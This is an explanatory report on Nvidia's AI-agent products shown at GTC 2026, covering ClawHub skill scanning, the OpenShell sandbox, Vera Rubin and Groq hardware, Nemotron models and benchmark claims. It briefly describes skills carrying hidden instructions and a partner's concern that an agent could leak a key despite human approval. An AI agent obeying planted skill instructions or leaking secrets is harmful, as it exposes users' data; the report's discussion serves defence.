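The clearest example of Nvidia's work is on ClawHub, the skill marketplace, where it contributed two features, according to OpenClaw. Skill Cards record who published a skill, what it can do and where it came from. SkillSpector scans skills for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and code that doesn't match the skill's description. An OpenAI Codex agent then weighs SkillSpector's findings with those of VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own scanner, and gives a verdict.

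SkillSpector raised concerns about 48.7 per cent of 67,453 skills, so its findings alone aren't enough for a user to decide which ones to avoid. It flagged three-quarters of the skills judged suspicious but only 14 of the 206 judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. The comparison somewhat favours VirusTotal, because its results helped determine the verdicts. SkillSpector also looks for different problems, such as a legitimate skill that can delete a company's data. Its findings are advisory and don't automatically block a skill.

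None of this gives Nvidia control of OpenClaw, because the foundation is independent and Nvidia's competitors for influence are at least as large. OpenClaw's blog describes security work with OpenAI and Tencent, and a post about Microsoft says that the company's Autopilot "is built on OpenClaw" and that Microsoft contributes code in return. Nvidia gets some practical benefits from taking part, such as an easier way to set up local models on PCs with its graphics cards.

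Nvidia has far more control over OpenShell, which it develops, than over OpenClaw. ET Newsroom, a University of Texas site, describes the company as building "the software layer that governs how AI agents behave". Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft are working with Nvidia to make their security products compatible with OpenShell. If companies come to rely on these integrations, Nvidia could have a lasting role in agent software whichever harness they use.

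Huang's claims can be true even when they serve Nvidia's interests, as his sales forecast did, and that forecast has held up very well. His commercial interest matters most for claims that nobody outside Nvidia can check, such as the 1,000-fold multiplier or the tenfold engineer, because he benefits from choosing a high number and has little reason to correct it. His choice of OpenClaw also deserves less weight because Nvidia profits from any popular agent, and lending a few engineers costs very little for a company that spends $9.2 billion a quarter on its operations. Nvidia would probably have backed another harness just as warmly if that one had become famous in January.

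## The other agent products at GTC 2026

Huang spent about ten minutes of his two-hour, 19-minute keynote on OpenClaw and NemoClaw. He presented much of the rest as equipment for agents too, including data centre chips, desktop computers and language models. The parts work together, but customers can replace most of them with a competitor's product. The free software is the easiest to replace and the chips are the hardest.

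### Data centre hardware

Vera Rubin, the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell systems, consists of seven chips and five kinds of rack that Nvidia designed to work as one computer. The main rack, the NVL72, connects 72 GPUs. According to Nvidia's transcript, Huang said the design suits agents because they generate many tokens, use tools and put heavy demands on memory.

Agents need fast token output because they work in steps, and each step depends on the one before. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens at each of 50 steps. The 25,000 tokens take more than eight minutes at 50 tokens a second, about one minute at 400, and 25 seconds at 1,000. Running more copies of the model would serve more agents but wouldn't make any single agent finish sooner.

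Huang said that designing a chip for the most total output conflicts with designing it for the fastest individual answer. Vera Rubin is better at total output, but he said it "runs out of steam" when a customer wants 1,000 tokens a second instead of 400. For those customers, Nvidia announced a rack of chips called the Groq 3 LPX. Nvidia had acquired the team behind the chips from the start-up Groq and licensed the technology.

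A Groq chip has very fast memory but only 500 MB of it, compared with 288 GB on a Rubin GPU. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) would need 2,000 Groq chips or four Rubin GPUs to hold it. Nvidia therefore uses the Rubin GPUs to process the prompt and do the calculations that refer back to earlier text, and the Groq chips to do the remaining calculations for each new token.

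Huang claimed a 35-fold improvement for the most expensive token services. But he suggested using Groq chips for only about a quarter of a data centre, and only where much of the work is coding or similarly valuable. Many OpenClaw jobs, such as checking a mailbox at 3 a.m., don't need the speed because nobody is waiting for the result. The fastest tokens would also be expensive. Huang imagined a researcher using 50 million a day at $150 per million, or $7,500 a day. An engineer earning $300,000 would get $600 a day under Huang's token budget, enough for only 4 million.

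Tool calls need ordinary processors (CPUs), because programs such as web browsers run mainly on them. If the model takes four seconds of a step and the tool takes six, doubling the model's speed only shortens the step from ten seconds to eight. Nvidia designed the Vera CPU to be fast at tasks that can't be split into parallel parts. Huang said it had twice the performance per watt of any other CPU, and he expected sales of Vera on its own to become a multi-billion-dollar business. A faster CPU won't help much, though, when the tool is waiting for an outside website to respond.

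Providers avoid reprocessing old text by keeping a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for each token. The cache grows with the conversation, so long conversations need a lot of memory, and Huang expected inputs to grow from about 100,000 tokens to millions. If an agent wakes every half hour, the data centre must either keep its cache in between or process the whole history again. Vera Rubin includes BlueField-4 STX storage racks, which can hold these caches.

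### Desktop machines

Nvidia also sells computers that can run the whole agent, including the model, in a home or office. The table shows roughly how much memory the Nemotron 3 models need at four bits per parameter, not counting memory for the conversation.

| Machine | Memory | Nemotron 3 model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| PC with an RTX graphics card | Varies | Nano, 30 billion parameters, about 15 GB |
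| DGX Spark | 128 GB | Super, 120 billion, about 60 GB |
| DGX Station | 748 GB | Ultra, 550 billion, about 275 GB |

Nvidia delivered the first DGX Station on 6 March to Andrej Karpathy, who had compared language models to an operating system in 2023. At GTC, it promoted the smaller machines as an answer to worries about privacy and token costs.

NemoClaw can run without any of these machines. VentureBeat (2026) reported that it runs on "any dedicated platform", although all the examples it gave were Nvidia products. Nvidia's minimum requirements list a processor, memory and disk space but no GPU. The claim that NemoClaw doesn't require Nvidia chips is therefore correct for the owner's computer. In April, however, NemoClaw called Nemotron 3 Super through Nvidia's cloud by default, according to NVIDIA's *Which Agent Runtime Natively Routes OpenClaw Inference to Nemotron 3 Super 120B?* (2026).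 An owner with no Nvidia hardware would still have used Nvidia's chips until they chose another model provider.

### The Nemotron 3 models and the Agent Toolkit

Nemotron 3 Super uses only 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token, so it needs less computation than its size suggests. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super with Agentic Coding Tools* identifies two main reasons why long agent runs fail: the agent drifts from the original task, or it makes a faulty tool request. Nvidia addresses the first problem with a context window of a million tokens, so that the original instructions can stay in the prompt. Most of the model's layers use a design called Mamba-2, in which doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the computation. In a standard language model, the computation needed to compare tokens with one another roughly quadruples.

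Nvidia trained Super partly on examples from its Chinese competitors' models. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that Nvidia fine-tuned Super on more than 7 million sample tasks and answers generated by DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and a Qwen programming model.

The Agent Toolkit packages these models with NemoClaw, OpenShell and a set of skills. The skills include AI-Q, for research across a company's documents and other sources, and cuOpt, for problems such as delivery routing. Nvidia has since added Switchyard, which can send planning to an expensive model and leave routine steps to a local Nemotron model (Morishige, 2026, *I attended Build a Claw Tokyo*).

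### One request through the layers

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to compare three suppliers' quotes with last year's orders and draft a recommendation.

| What happens | Part of Nvidia's stack | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The harness receives the message and assembles the prompt | OpenClaw, which NemoClaw installs | Hermes Agent or LangChain Deep Agents |
| The sandbox checks the call to the model | OpenShell | ZeroClaw's built-in sandbox |
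| The model reads the quotes and requests last year's orders | Nemotron 3 Super | Claude, GPT or Qwen |
| Chips in a data centre run the model | Rubin GPUs, with Groq chips for extra speed | Google's AI chips, if the model is Gemini |
| A processor runs the database and spreadsheet tools | Vera CPU, if the agent is in a data centre | An Intel or AMD processor |
| The data centre keeps the KV cache for the next step | BlueField-4 STX | Another company's storage |

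The last four rows repeat until the draft is ready. The manager's company can itself change the harness, sandbox and model, but the model provider usually chooses the chips and can't switch them as easily.

Replacing OpenClaw might even improve the results. In *WildClawBench*, Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran four models on the same 60 tasks in four harnesses. All four models scored higher in Hermes Agent than in OpenClaw, by 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 scored highest in Codex.

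### The Nemotron Coalition

At GTC, Nvidia also announced a group of companies that would help it build open models. NVIDIA (2026) listed eight founding members and what it expected from each.

| Member | Known for | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Image models | Work with images and other media |
| Cursor | A programming tool | Performance requirements and test data |
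| LangChain | Software for building agents | Reliable tool use and long tasks |
| Mistral AI | Language models | Joint development of the first model |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience with widely used AI systems |
| Reflection AI | Open models | Dependable open systems |
| Sarvam AI | Models for Indian languages | Language and voice AI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI research and model customisation | Data |

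The members get a strong free model to build on without paying the full cost of training it, and Nvidia gets their data and expertise. But the announcement says only that members "may contribute" these things, and several of them develop competing models.

The coalition's first model, developed with Mistral, is to be the basis of Nemotron 4. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reported that Nvidia wanted Nemotron 4 to challenge the best open models. Nvidia announced on 1 December that the first version, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027, about a year after the coalition began. *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Databricks and CrowdStrike among the coalition's partners, and two more security companies, ReversingLabs and Veracode, as new members.

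### The "top three" slide

Late in the keynote, Huang showed a slide of Nemotron 3 in OpenClaw and told the audience to "look at the top three", which he called the three best models in the world. eWeek's *Everything Nvidia Just Announced at GTC 2026* (2026) described Nemotron 3 as "top-3 on the OpenClaw leaderboard", but the leaderboard doesn't belong to OpenClaw. The test was almost certainly PinchBench, because Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* describes Huang putting PinchBench on screen at GTC. Kilo makes PinchBench and sells hosted OpenClaw agents.

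The first version of PinchBench gave an agent 23 tasks, such as creating a calendar event or summarising a spreadsheet. Automatic checks and a language model graded the results. Kilo had early access to Nemotron 3 Super and ran the test three times. The model averaged 84.7 per cent, with a best run of 85.6 per cent. NVIDIA reports the best-run figure without mentioning the average.

That choice affects the ranking. In Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, a list from about June, Gemini 3 Pro, MiniMax M2.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had best runs of around 95 per cent but averages of only 81 to 83 per cent. All four were available before GTC. Nemotron 3 Super had a higher average than any of them but a lower best run. It could therefore plausibly have been in the top three by average in March, but not by best run, which is the kind of score Nvidia quoted.

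The test also had serious flaws, which Kilo listed when it released version 2.0 with 148 tasks. An agent that completed one easy task perfectly could outrank one that averaged 94.8 per cent on all 23 tasks. Grading also sometimes began before the record of the agent's work was complete.

By the time of the June list, Nvidia had released the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, which came fifth with an average of 89.9 per cent. The fast version of Claude Opus 4.8 led with 93.5 per cent. Third-placed Kimi K2.6 had an average time of 79 seconds, compared with two and a half hours for Ultra, so Kimi's score probably came from only a few tasks. Without Kimi, Ultra would have been fourth. Ultra was also the most consistent model on the list. Super was not among the 20 models shown, although its March average would have put it tenth.

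Nemotron models do less well on harder tests, or aren't included in them. *WildClawBench* has no Nemotron among the 31 models in its August ranking for OpenClaw, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 67.2 per cent. When Kilo ran Ultra on Terminal Bench 2.0, the model completed 19.1 per cent of the command-line tasks. That fits the assessment of Nvidia's Kenji Tanaka, who told an audience in Tokyo in July that Ultra was good at following instructions but admitted that it had some shortcomings in coding. Ultra was a strong open model for everyday OpenClaw tasks last summer, but these results don't put it among the three best models in the world.

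### What Nvidia had shipped by December

| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Shipped |
| Vera CPU | In production since March |
| Groq 3 LPX | Planned for about the third quarter; shipment unconfirmed |
| DGX Spark and DGX Station | Delivered to customers |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Released shortly before GTC |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Released on 4 June |
| Agent Toolkit | Available, but NemoClaw was still an early preview in October |
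| Nemotron 4 | First model due in early 2027 |

Nvidia confirmed the Vera Rubin shipments in its November results. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the system brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Nvidia named Perplexity, Palantir and ServiceNow as early users of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### The Build-a-Claw workshops

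Nvidia used its Build-a-Claw events to get developers to try this stack. The Information reported that the tent in San Jose was one of the most popular places at the conference on the Tuesday. Luke Wignall, an Nvidia marketing director who helped organise it, said many visitors wanted to test an agent before setting up their own. One college student asked her agent to help her find jobs and prepare her résumé.

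Other visitors came with work in mind. Clayton Littlejohn, a software consultant at the insurer Nationwide, brought his own DGX Spark and built an agent to assess how ready the insurance industry is for robots and similar machines. He told Nvidia's live blog that he liked keeping everything local and that NemoClaw added guardrails a company could trust. Nvidia had released the software that week, so this was a first impression.

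The Tokyo event on 15 July was so crowded that some people reportedly waited 45 minutes to get in. The organisers had planned to limit each of the nine demonstrations to about five people, but eventually gave up on the limit. In one demonstration, an agent controlled a robot simulator. Huang arrived unannounced at about five o'clock, compared personal AI with the arrival of the personal computer 40 years earlier, and handed signed DGX Sparks to two raffle winners. Nvidia also took the workshop to London, but there are few published accounts from attendees.

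Morishige, who already owned a DGX Spark, came away enthusiastic but also reported a more cautious talk by Yoh Sato of Fixstars, an Nvidia partner. Fixstars had helped develop a risk management system for businesses and used NemoClaw in it because human approval alone couldn't stop an agent from leaking a key. Sato warned that guardrails work only in situations the designer has anticipated, and that a company can't eliminate the risk of leaking what it puts in a prompt.
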